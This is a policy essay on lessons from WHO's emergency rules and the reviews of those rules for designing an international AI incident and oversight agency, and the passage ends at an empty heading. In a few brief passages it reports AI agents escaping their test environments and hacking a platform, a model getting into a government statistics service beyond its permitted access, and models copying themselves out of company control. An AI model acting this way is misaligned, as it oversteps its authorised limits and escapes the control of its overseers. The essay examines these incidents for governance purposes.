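# Designing an International AI Agency: Lessons from the Reviews of WHO's Emergency Response

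## The health emergency rules, the panels that reviewed them, and the proposed AI bodies

An international AI agency would be an intergovernmental body that monitors the most capable AI systems, sets rules for them, or coordinates the response when one of them does harm. As of December 2026 no such agency exists, though scholars and diplomats have proposed several kinds. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, has played a similar role for infectious disease since 1948. It administers rules that oblige governments to report dangerous outbreaks, and its head, the Director-General, can declare a global emergency. Three emergencies have severely tested this system since 2009: that year's influenza pandemic, the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and COVID-19. After each one, panels of outside experts examined what WHO and its member states had done. AI has nothing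 comparable to their reports, which form an unusually detailed public record of how an international alarm system fails. The years since have also shown which reforms governments would accept.

### How an alert travels from a clinic to Geneva

WHO's rules on outbreaks are the International Health Regulations (IHR). Earlier versions, dating from 1951, covered a short list of named diseases, by the end only cholera, plague and yellow fever. SARS, a new respiratory disease that crossed borders in 2002 and 2003, was not on the list, so governments had no duty under the IHR to report it. WHO's members had been revising the rules since 1995 without much urgency, but after SARS they finished quickly. They approved the present IHR in May 2005, and the new rules took effect in 2007. These rely mainly on a general test for any event that might threaten other countries. Drafters of reporting rules for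 AI incidents will also have to choose between a list and a general test, and SARS is a good argument against relying on a list.

The chain has seven steps.

1. A clinic, laboratory or local health office notices more illness or death than the place and season would explain, and reports it upwards. The IHR require every state party (a country that the Regulations bind) to maintain the "core capacities" for this work, meaning the ability to detect, report and respond.
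2. National authorities assess an urgent report within 48 hours. They ask four questions. Is the public health impact serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Could it spread across borders? Might other countries restrict travel or trade because of it? Two yes answers oblige the state to notify WHO. A few diseases, smallpox and SARS among them, count automatically.
3. The National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO must be able to reach at any hour, sends the notification within 24 hours of that assessment.
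4. WHO makes its own assessment. It can also start from the other end: its staff pick up a news story or a tip from another government and ask the state concerned to verify it. The state owes a first reply within 24 hours.
5. If the event looks grave enough, the Director-General convenes an Emergency Committee of experts from a standing roster. The affected country can put its case to them.
6. The Director-General decides whether the event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the formal alarm. It must be an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The committee only advises. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared a PHEIC over mpox although his committee had not reached agreement.
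7. The Director-General issues temporary recommendations to governments, on matters such as screening and travel. They lapse after three months unless the Director-General renews them.

On paper, a country has at most three days to notify WHO after an urgent report reaches the national level. WHO Directors-General declared eight public health emergencies of international concern (PHEICs) between 2009 and 2024.

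WHO has almost no power to give orders to states parties. They are legally bound to notify WHO, answer its verification requests and maintain core capacities, but WHO cannot penalise a government that ignores these duties. The IHR define temporary recommendations as non-binding advice. WHO cannot send investigators into a country that refuses them, and it cannot close or reopen a border. A government that goes well beyond the recommendations, for instance by refusing entry to travellers, must give WHO its public health reasons within 48 hours, and WHO may ask it to reconsider. Two states can take a dispute to arbitration only if both agree. The Director-General's one substantial power is to declare an emergency, which requires consulting the affected country but not obtaining its consent.

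WHO's constitution allows its members, meeting each year as the World Health Assembly, to pass regulations that bind every member except those that reject them or enter reservations before a deadline. National parliaments do not have to ratify the regulations first. An AI agency, by contrast, would almost certainly have to start from an ordinary treaty, which binds only the countries that take steps to join it.

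### The reviews and the reforms

Of the six reviews that matter most for designing an alarm system, one followed the 2009 influenza pandemic, three followed Ebola and two followed COVID-19. The best known is by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf. In *Expert independent panel calls for urgent reform of pandemic prevention and response* (2021), the statement that launched its report, the panel judged the existing system "clearly unfit" to stop another new and highly infectious pathogen.

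| Review | Published | Chair | Who appointed it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHR Review Committee on H1N1 influenza | May 2011 | Harvey Fineberg | WHO Director-General | The IHR had helped, but the world remained ill-prepared for a severe pandemic. |
| Ebola Interim Assessment Panel | July 2015 | Barbara Stocking | WHO Director-General, at the request of WHO's Executive Board | WHO had neither the capacity nor the organisational culture to run a full emergency response. |
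| Harvard-LSHTM panel on Ebola | November 2015 | Peter Piot | Harvard's Global Health Institute and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine | The epidemic exposed deep failures across the international system, WHO's late alarm among the worst. |
| UN High-level Panel on the Global Response to Health Crises | Early 2016 | Jakaya Kikwete | UN Secretary-General | Governments underestimated the risk of a major epidemic and had prepared far too little for one. |
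| The Independent Panel | May 2021 | Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf | WHO Director-General, after a World Health Assembly resolution | The alarm over COVID-19 came too late, and many countries then lost the month of February 2020. |
| IHR Review Committee on COVID-19 | May 2021 | Lothar Wieler | WHO Director-General, after the same resolution | The IHR were largely sound, but states parties had neither prepared nor complied as the rules required. |

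WHO's own head appointed four of the six panels, which affects how much weight their findings can carry. The two COVID-19 reviews came from the same resolution and reported in the same month, but Wieler's committee put more of the blame on governments that had not applied the existing rules, while the Independent Panel wanted to rebuild much of the system. The Independent Panel asked that WHO have authority to publish information about an outbreak immediately, without a government's approval, and to send experts at the shortest possible notice. It also wanted higher membership fees, an end to earmarked gifts, and a council of leaders to hold governments to account. Someone designing an AI agency would conclude from Wieler's committee alone that compliance is the problem, and from the Independent Panel alone that WHO needs more power. Both conclusions can be true, but they lead to different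 designs for an AI agency.

Sirleaf complained in 2021 that the storage rooms of the UN and of national capitals were full of earlier reviews. Reforms have followed, but slowly. In 2016, after Ebola, WHO set up its Health Emergencies Programme, which gave emergency work a single line of command, with its own staff and budget, across headquarters and regional offices. Changing the IHR took longer. WHO's members formally began work on amendments in May 2022 and adopted them on 1 June 2024. Among other changes, the amendments add a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. They entered into force for most states parties on 19 September 2025. The United States rejected them in July 2025 and left WHO in January 2026. Several other governments, including Italy's, also rejected them.

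The Independent Panel had asked for a pandemic convention within six months. WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, four years after that request, and it cannot open for signature until they complete an annex on sharing pathogens. The Independent Panel kept tracking the reforms after its mandate ended and published the reports *Losing Time* in 2021, *Transforming or Tinkering?* in 2022 and *No Time to Gamble* in 2024.

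### What an AI agency might do

Proposals for an AI agency often combine jobs that need different staff, powers and degrees of trust between governments. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) separates these jobs into eight functions: safety research, building consensus about risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, spreading access to it, setting standards, helping countries apply the standards, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as advanced chips. It groups these functions into four model institutions, each with precedents in other fields.

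Scientific work is the least contentious. Ho and colleagues propose a Commission on Frontier AI, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), in which experts would assess the evidence and report to governments. They worry mainly that there is little evidence to assess. The IPCC report they cite for comparison had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers, and climate scientists worked in a mature discipline, which helped protect them from political pressure. Their second scientific model, the AI Safety Project, resembles CERN, the European physics laboratory, and would bring researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models. However, developers might not grant enough access, and the project could draw safety researchers away from the companies that have the risky systems.

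An Advanced AI Governance Organization would write safety standards and help countries put them into domestic law, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does for aviation. The paper describes a conflict between acting quickly and including many countries, because international standards take years, while a model at the frontier one year is outdated and widely available the next. It suggests that small groups of leading AI states may have to handle urgent risks first, although this would reduce legitimacy and other countries might refuse to join later.

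The fourth model, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would expand access to advanced AI in poorer countries, as Gavi does for vaccines. It has little to do with raising alarms, but access could serve as a reward for joining the rest of the regime. However, a body that distributes powerful general-purpose systems might also distribute dangerous ones.

Monitoring can be more or less intrusive. Countries can report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An international body can check whether a country's regulations and enforcement meet the standard. Inspectors can also visit sites, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear facilities to verify that states keep their promises about weapons. Most people who call for an "IAEA for AI" have this kind of inspection in mind. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets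 out a staged AI version. It would grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes and start with joint tests of new models. Later it would agree safeguards and monitor them, and only at the end would it try audits and inspections of data centres.

Belfield's case for the nuclear analogy rests on hardware. Training a frontier model took huge, visible data centres and chips from very few suppliers, so inspectors would have identifiable sites and companies to check. By his count, many steps of the AI supply chain have one to three companies, while each controlled nuclear item has six to 59 manufacturers. He acknowledges that the scheme would be much less useful if better algorithms or distributed training reduced the need for concentrated computing power. It also assumes strong domestic regulation to build on, but President Trump revoked one of Belfield's examples, President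 Biden's Executive Order 14110, in January 2025.

Certifying national regulators would give some of the benefit of inspection with less intrusion. The agency would examine whether a country supervises its AI companies properly, rather than inspect the companies itself. Ho and colleagues suggest that states could refuse AI imports from uncertified countries, and compare this with states that close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification. Belfield would bar countries without a certified regime from importing advanced chips. This design is the closest to the IHR, which also work through national authorities and require each country to maintain certain capacities. WHO, however, has never had anything as valuable as chips to withhold. The scheme's obvious weakness is that it would put the least pressure on the countries that make the chips and models.

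The eight functions do not include managing emergencies, although much of the public discussion since has concerned incidents. Wasil (2024) partly fills this gap in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, pointing out that the IAEA, besides inspecting, has an Incident and Emergency Centre that spreads information during a nuclear crisis and lets countries ask for help. An AI counterpart could keep crisis communication channels working and make sure that developers have emergency plans.

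WHO's experience is most relevant to this emergency function. It offers some lessons about rule-making but few about inspection, because WHO has so little power to inspect. The IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), are better guides to inspection, though Wasil finds that they face the same obstacle as WHO at a later stage, after they have found a violation. The IAEA's inspectors established that Iran had broken its obligations, but the agency could only refer the matter to the UN Security Council. Sanctions and a 2015 deal followed, and the deal lost much of its force after the United States withdrew in 2018. OPCW rules allow a challenge inspection at 12 hours' notice. When the organisation found Syria in violation, it suspended the country's privileges, but Russia then blocked stronger measures in the Security Council.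 Inspectors can establish what happened, but the large powers decide whether anything follows, and for AI those powers are also the countries with the most to inspect.

### What exists in December 2026

Two UN bodies, both created by the General Assembly in August 2025, come closest to the scientific function. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. Its mandate, like the IPCC's, is to produce summaries that are relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a recurring meeting for governments and others, with sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can make binding rules, inspect anyone or declare an emergency, but the panel has begun to write about actual incidents. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security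 Council* (2026), the panel published an account in September 2026 of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and hacked the platform Hugging Face in July. That account came about two months after the event, and an alarm would have to be faster.

On 23 September 2026 France, which then held the Security Council's presidency, convened the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also rejected "a globalist scheme of control" in a post on X. The United States has also asked the G20 to stay out of AI regulation. Taken literally, the US objection covers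 even a modest agency with WHO's powers, as well as an inspectorate, and the United States has already withdrawn from WHO.

China, unlike the United States, publicly supports a new international AI organisation. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Beijing offered to host it in Shanghai. The Center on International Cooperation describes the two countries as having answered France "from opposite positions". Beijing has been content to talk bilaterally with Washington. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, by the Chinese account, Xi Jinping told Trump that the two governments could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology. China gives up little by supporting a new organisation while the United States refuses to join one, so its position does not yet show how much inspection or reporting it would accept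 at home.

The one new arrangement with an emergency purpose is a US-China channel for AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the idea to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 and kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Days later Xi made a state visit to Washington, and both governments announced agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives the two official texts, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House promised "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. China's State Council used the same phrase with "AI" in place of "SI". Both governments gave the channel one sentence and also announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits.

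The channel looks far less detailed than the IHR. A state party to the IHR uses four questions to decide what it must report, has 24 hours to report it and must keep an office that can respond at any time. The White House did not define an incident, as Stan notes, although the original American proposal concerned incidents that threaten national security. Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the two sides would alert each other to serious incidents and expected to compare methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public information on who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what should happen after one. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in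 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. The publicised result was an agreement that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, but neither government explained how that would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

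A bilateral channel also excludes other countries. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model gained access to non-public parts of an Australian government Medicare statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia's prime minister disclosed the intrusion on 23 September. An agreement between the United States and China would not have obliged anyone to tell Australia. Under the IHR, a notification goes to WHO, which can then inform every state party.

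António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made the broadest appeal for something more on 23 November 2026, at the close of a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. He urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, and asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's own Call to Action dealt mostly with investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Guterres did not outline an agency, and his term ends on 31 December, so a successor would have to press for the framework. A year is very little time, given that WHO's members took two years to agree on amendments to the IHR, even with a legal text already in force, a permanent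 secretariat and a recent pandemic.

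## Deciding which health lessons apply to AI

Before copying the health panels' recommendations, diplomats with a year to draft a framework for AI would need to know how good the panels' evidence was and whether a lesson about disease still holds for software that a company owns.

### How the panels reached their findings

The Independent Panel worked from September 2020 to May 2021. By January 2021 it had reviewed hundreds of documents and held almost 100 interviews, according to its *Second report on progress* (2021). It also held 15 round tables with experts, invited submissions from governments and the public, and read internal WHO correspondence. From this material it reconstructed a chronology up to the end of March 2020, which supports much of its main report, *COVID-19* (2021).

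The chronologies are the panels' most reliable findings, because investigators can check a date against several records. The Independent Panel established, for example, that WHO learned of the outbreak by three routes on 31 December 2019. Taiwan's disease control agency emailed to ask about news reports, the alert website ProMED posted a translated Chinese news story, and WHO's office in China spotted a public bulletin from Wuhan's health commission.

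Explaining why some countries did better than others is harder. Haldane, Foo and colleagues compared 28 national responses for the Independent Panel in *Health systems resilience in managing the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021). They chose countries by reported deaths per 100,000 people on 6 November 2020, taking the populous countries with the best and worst results and a selection from the middle. They extracted 62 items of information on each country from published work and gathered 45 interviews and written submissions. They also studied six countries in depth and asked national experts to check the data. The Panel concluded that countries which acted early and comprehensively fared much better.

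That conclusion is plausible, but the method could not prove it. The researchers knew which countries had done well before they looked for reasons, and a low death count can also reflect a young population or too little testing. The 45 interviews and submissions amount to fewer than two per country, and some came from the governments under study. Haldane and colleagues say their analysis applies only to the period they examined, which ended before vaccines arrived.

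The reviews had nothing to compare WHO with, since there is only one WHO. The Independent Panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a public health emergency of international concern by 22 January 2020, eight days before the Director-General declared one. Nobody knows how much difference an earlier declaration would have made, and most governments did little for weeks after the actual one. The Panel acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight. A panel that meets after a disaster will find the warnings people missed, but it has little reason to count the similar warnings that came to nothing. The reviews are therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a faster system would raise, although the review of the 2009 pandemic is a partial exception, because that virus proved milder than many had feared.

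The panels also depended on what governments chose to tell them. The Independent Panel could request documents but not compel anyone to provide them. This limit matters most for the first weeks in Wuhan, because the officials who knew the most about that period also had the most to lose from disclosing it.

WHO's Director-General appointed Clark and Sirleaf as co-chairs of the Independent Panel and asked them to choose the other members. The panel's *Terms of Reference* (2020) justify this arrangement as a way to ensure "maximum independence". Devex's *Here's what we know so far about the COVID-19 independent panel* reported that health experts wanted the panel to be independent of WHO's member states as well. The co-chairs' choices included Zhong Nanshan, who had advised the Chinese government on the outbreak, and Preeti Sudan, who had been India's health secretary during its first months.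 Such people know how officials make decisions in a crisis, but they are not really outsiders.

Agreement between panels with different sponsors would ease this worry, and the Ebola panels agreed on a good deal. *Post-Ebola reforms* (2017), by Moon, Leigh and colleagues, compared seven major reports, chosen partly for the diversity of their authors. All seven blamed poor compliance with the IHR for much of the slow response. However, the panels drew on overlapping circles of experts, and Peter Piot, who had chaired one of the panels, co-wrote the paper. The two COVID-19 reviews were not fully separate either, because the Independent Panel's terms of reference had it rely mainly on Wieler's committee to assess how the IHR had functioned.

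The review panels are more trustworthy on what happened and when than on what would have prevented it. Their recommendations are informed proposals, and the evidence that they work has to come from what happened after governments adopted them.

### Where an AI incident differs from an outbreak

A company will usually see an AI incident first, and it may hold the only record of what its model did until a victim notices something wrong. News of a disease outbreak spreads more easily because patients turn up at different hospitals. In Wuhan, hospital doctors noticed the unusual pneumonia and sent a sample to a private laboratory on 24 December. City officials issued urgent notices to hospitals on 30 December, and the press had one of them by the next morning. An agency that scanned the news for AI incidents, as WHO does for outbreaks, would therefore catch less. Companies would need a duty to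 report, and because treaties bind governments, national law would have to impose it.

Unlike a virus, an AI system has an owner who may be able to stop it. A company can suspend a model that runs on its own servers without waiting for 196 governments to act. An agency's most useful early act might then be to confirm that the company had stopped the system and to warn others who run similar ones. The company loses this control if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) or if it has published them. Ownership also creates legal liability, which gives the company a reason to keep quiet about problems.

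Secrecy is a bigger obstacle in AI than in health. Chinese scientists published a genome of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020, and laboratories abroad could start work on it at once. Investigators of an AI incident might need training methods, model weights or details of unpatched software flaws. Companies guard these as trade secrets, and armed forces may want them for weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a similar difficulty in US cooperation on nuclear safety with Russia and China. Help with the more complex safety technologies required a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

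Outbreaks can begin anywhere, so the IHR place the same duties on every state party. By contrast, a few companies in the United States and China build most of the leading AI models. An AI agency would have far fewer organisations to watch than WHO does, but it would achieve little if either country stayed out. Negotiations over new technologies tend to go slowly when a few states have much larger stakes than the rest, or when industry knows much more than governments. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) finds that AI meets both conditions.

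There is also no agreed unit for counting AI incidents. When WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency, it had counted 98 cases in 18 countries outside China, and it could count again a week later. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that harms from AI often lack such clear boundaries. A cyberattack might spread into a laboratory's safety systems, psychological harm might build up slowly among vulnerable users, and a model might copy itself out of a company's control without doing anything further. Unless an agency can say whether these are three incidents of one kind, it cannot tell whether a problem is growing. This matters less for the first report, since the four questions a state party asks under the IHR do not require a count, but it would matter a great deal for deciding when an emergency had begun or ended.

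### Where the two are alike

Early signals are ambiguous in both fields. At the end of December 2019 there were signs that the new virus was passing between people, but no proof. Many early patients had visited one seafood market, yet later studies could link only 55–66% of the early confirmed cases to it. A strange entry in an AI company's logs might likewise come from a software bug, a human intruder, a badly designed test or a model acting against instructions.

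Those who report an outbreak or an AI incident bear the consequences, while others get most of the benefit. Moon and colleagues point out that governments may withhold reports if they expect other countries to respond with unjustified trade and travel bans. An AI company that reports an incident can expect lawsuits, lost customers and attention from regulators. Mengesha finds the same imbalance in preparing for AI emergencies, because a firm that slows its work or pays for standby capacity also protects its competitors' customers.

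Harm crosses borders, as Australia found when an American company's model got into its Medicare statistics service. Delay can also cause irreversible harm. The coronavirus had reached 18 countries when WHO declared an emergency and 114 six weeks later, on 11 March 2020, and no later measure could undo that spread. Likewise, a company that discovers a theft of model weights too late cannot recall the copies.

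These similarities concern incentives and timing, while most of the differences concern who holds the information and who can act on it. The panels' explanations of why people kept quiet or waited should therefore apply to AI better than their proposals for which office should do what.

### Three questions to ask of each lesson

1. Is the cause of the failure present in AI? If it is absent, the lesson is irrelevant, however well the panels documented it.
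2. Are the conditions that the remedy needs present? If they are missing, the warning still stands but AI needs a different remedy, or someone has to create the conditions first.
3. Has the remedy worked in practice? Governments often adopt a reform on paper, and a reform without results is still only a proposal.

The International Health Regulations (IHR) require every state party to name a contact point, the National IHR Focal Point, so that others know whom to call in an emergency. This rule is a good small test of whether a health lesson applies to AI. The same problem exists in AI, where who will staff the US-China incident channel is still an open question.

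The remedy needs an office that learns of incidents and has the authority to report them. Many of the national focal points that notify WHO have lacked that authority. Packer, Halabi and colleagues (2021) surveyed them in late 2019 for *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, and 121 of 196 replied. Of those, 41% said that lack of authority affected timely notification, and over 35% needed clearance from other ministries or agencies before notifying WHO. Respondents also cited fear of damage to the country's image (40%) and to tourism or trade (33%). An AI contact point would face the same pressures and would also depend on companies and security agencies for information. In the United States and China, it would need a domestic law that required developers to report to it and allowed it to notify other countries without a series of approvals. In other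 countries, its main job would be to receive warnings, which requires much less authority.

By 2012, all but one state party had set up a focal point as the rule required, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. But focal points do not always respond. WHO's Western Pacific office has tested those in its region in 16 exercises since 2008. *Exercise Crystal* (Goddard, Khut and Samaan, 2025) reports that, on average, WHO could reach 99% of participants by email but only 64% by telephone, and 80% notified WHO of the simulated event. In the 2023 exercise, which used a radiological event instead of a disease, only 52% contacted another agency in their own country. That is a bad sign for any AI incident that is first handled by a technology ministry but goes on to affect a hospital or a power grid.

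Real events are harder than exercises. China had a focal point in December 2019, but WHO first heard of the outbreak through three routes, none of which was a notification from the focal point. In Packer and colleagues' survey, 28% of respondents said they usually took 48 to 72 hours to notify WHO after deciding that an event qualified, although the legal limit is 24. The 2024 amendments keep the focal points and also require each country to name a National IHR Authority to coordinate implementation of the rules across government. It is too early to know whether this will help.

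The contact-point rule is still worth copying for AI because it costs little and someone has to be available to answer calls. Contact points help governments send messages they have already decided to send, but there is little evidence that they make reluctant governments do so. An AI version should therefore come with reporting duties for companies and regular telephone tests, some unannounced.

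### Objections to borrowing from other regimes

Some scholars doubt that AI governance should borrow from older regimes at all, and most of that debate has concerned nuclear weapons. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and she summarizes the objections. Critics argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They also say that software is hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, experts disagree about the dangers, and the technology changes fast and unpredictably.

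Several of these objections apply less strongly to a comparison with disease. A new virus is also hard to detect and quick to spread, and in January 2020 experts disagreed about how dangerous the new coronavirus was. The role of private companies is a more serious problem for the comparison, because the IHR assume that a government's own health system will find the event.

Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance. It can supply concepts, help people avoid old mistakes and make them more willing to consider ambitious proposals. Learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. One of her cautionary cases is the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put atomic energy under international control. According to one account she cites, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Rival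 states would probably reject an AI treaty that froze one country's lead for the same reason, whether or not software resembles uranium.

The reply is less convincing for ambitious proposals, since governments discussed the Baruch Plan seriously and it still failed. Analogies also risk becoming impossible to criticise if similarities and differences both count in their favour. Asking about cause, conditions and results at least makes it possible to reject a lesson.

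Another objection is that a single central agency may be the wrong thing to build. Cihon and colleagues set out the arguments for and against one. In its favor, a central body has more influence over governments, avoids duplicated work and is easier for poor countries to attend than a dozen separate forums. Separate bodies can also work against each other. The treaty protecting the ozone layer, for example, long encouraged substitute chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases.

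However, central institutions are slow to create. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Central institutions can also be brittle, because lobbyists can focus on a single body and its failure can discredit later attempts. Cihon and colleagues give the example of undue corporate influence on WHO during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Fineberg's review committee found no evidence of malfeasance, but WHO's own head had appointed the committee, so the example mainly shows how hard it is to settle such a charge.

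The most serious difficulty Cihon and colleagues identify is a trade-off between wide membership and strict rules. WHO accepted weak powers in exchange for wide membership, and the United States still left, so weak rules may attract members but do not guarantee that they stay. Cihon and colleagues conclude that the design of institutions matters more than whether they are centralised, and that locking in one bad institution could be worse than having several. They suggest periodic renegotiation and expiry dates for rules to keep a central body adaptable.

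There is a stronger case for one central place to receive warnings than for one global regulator. A government with an urgent warning should not have to work out which of five organisations to call, but different bodies can still set standards or carry out inspections. Mengesha would borrow even less from WHO. He considers the IHR's time limits for passing on a warning a useful model, but cautions that health regimes had decades to build trust, and AI may not have that long. He proposes a registry where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans in advance for specified emergencies. He thinks openness might substantially improve coordination even without binding commitments. WHO's experience gives some reason to doubt this, since governments have delayed reports even when the law required them within a day.

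## Getting early reports of an incident

Emergency responders can act only on incidents they know about, and the people who learn of an incident first often have reasons to delay reporting it. COVID-19 is an unusually clear example of how early reports get passed on, because investigators could date most of the steps between the first official notices in Wuhan and WHO's warning to the world six days later.

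### The first week of COVID-19

The Independent Panel traced what happened after 30 December 2019, when the Wuhan Municipal Health Commission sent the city's hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause.

| Date | Step | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December, morning | The business news outlet Finance Sina reports on one of the notices. | Open |
| 31 December | Taiwan's disease control agency sees the coverage and emails WHO through the IHR reporting system to ask for details. | Official, prompted by the press |
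| 31 December | ProMED posts a machine translation of the story, and a system that scans open sources brings it to the attention of WHO headquarters. | Open |
| 31 December, afternoon | Wuhan's health commission publishes a bulletin on 27 cases. WHO's China office sees it and informs the regional office. | Open |
| 1 January | WHO's regional office asks China for more information. | Official |
| 3 January | The regional office requests verification under the IHR. Chinese officials brief WHO the same day on 44 cases. | Official |
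| 4 January | WHO posts about the cases on Twitter. | Open |
| 5 January | WHO alerts all governments through the IHR's Event Information System and publishes its first outbreak notice. | Official and open |

Everything WHO learned on 31 December came from published material, since even the Taiwanese email was a question about press reports. WHO learned of the outbreak through open sources in about a day, and received the first details through the official channel three days later.

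WHO's regional office was responsible for part of that delay. It waited until 3 January to invoke the verification procedure, and Chinese officials briefed WHO that same day. The Panel still called WHO "rapid and assiduous" in spreading the early alert, which seems generous given that the warning reached governments five days after WHO first heard.

The legal deadlines explain little of what went wrong. If Beijing learned of the cluster on 30 December, it had 48 hours to assess the report and another 24 to notify WHO. That time ran out on 2 January, one day before the briefing, so meeting the deadlines would have gained only about a day. Wuhan's doctors were already worried before either deadline applied, and for that earlier period the IHR require only that local staff report "immediately".

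A first report can also leave out a lot. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome of the virus by 2 January, but the public had no sequence until 11 January. Chinese experts publicly confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. Rules for AI incidents would need deadlines for updates as well as for the first report.

The Panel contrasted software, which sifts news and online posts continuously, with governments and WHO, which pass information along more slowly, step by step, under rules on confidentiality and verification. The Panel wanted both processes to work almost instantly. That is realistic for the software, but verification usually depends on an official who is willing to answer.

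### Why WHO can act on unofficial reports

The IHR that applied before 2007 relied on governments to report their own outbreaks, and SARS showed the weakness of this. The disease appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002, and on 10 February 2003 someone asked on ProMED about rumours of deaths there. China reported 305 cases and five deaths to WHO the next day. WHO's staff had followed such rumours for years, with help from a Canadian system that had scanned the news since 1997, but the IHR gave them no clear right to an answer from governments.

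In May 2003 the World Health Assembly asked the Director-General to take unofficial reports into account, and the 2005 revision added this to the IHR. WHO may now assess a report from any source, but it must consult the state concerned and try to verify the report before acting on it. WHO can keep the source's name confidential where it has good reason. A government that expects WHO to hear about an outbreak anyway gains less by staying silent.

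The 2024 amendments changed little about notification and kept the 48-hour and 24-hour limits. The annex containing the four questions now names clusters of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause among the events a state must assess with those questions. Wuhan's cluster fits that description, but the old text already covered events of unknown cause. In 2022 the United States proposed dropping WHO's duty to consult the affected government before acting on an unofficial report, but the members kept it. The amendments may help an official who is unsure whether an event must be reported, but they do little about an official who would rather not report it.

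### The penalty for reporting

The Panel concluded that health officials, from local offices up to international bodies, "only see downsides" in drawing attention to an outbreak that might spread. A city official may anger superiors by raising a false alarm, and a health ministry may scare away tourists. If the outbreak dies out, nobody thanks the person who reported it, even when the report helped stop it.

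Individuals who raise the alarm can be punished more directly. Li Wenliang, an ophthalmologist in Wuhan, warned former classmates in a private chat on 30 December 2019 about patients with a SARS-like illness. On 3 January, the day WHO requested verification, police made him sign a reprimand for spreading false statements. He died of COVID-19 five weeks later.

Countries can suffer for reporting too, as South Africa did in November 2021. Its scientists found a heavily mutated coronavirus variant. The government reported it to WHO on 24 November and announced it publicly the next day. That evening Britain said it would suspend flights from six southern African countries from noon on 26 November. WHO named the variant Omicron on the 26th. The same day, EU governments agreed to suspend travel from seven countries in the region, and the United States announced restrictions on travel from eight,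 effective from the 29th. By WHO's count, 56 countries had travel measures in place by 28 November.

South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans amounted to "punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa reported the variant. The bans may have given some countries a little more time, but they could not keep Omicron out of countries it had already reached. Britain lifted its restrictions in mid-December and the United States on 31 December.

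A health minister watching the Omicron travel bans would have learned that good surveillance and a prompt report could lead to a country losing its flights within two days. WHO had advised against the bans but could not prevent them. Nobody can show that another country later hid a variant because of them. Six months before Omicron, the Panel had written that governments must create incentives for early action, but the four recommendations it attached to that passage contain none. The WHO reforms since then have not added any.

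The penalties for an AI company come from customers, courts and regulators, and an AI agency's promise of leniency would not bind any of them.

### What AI laws require in December 2026

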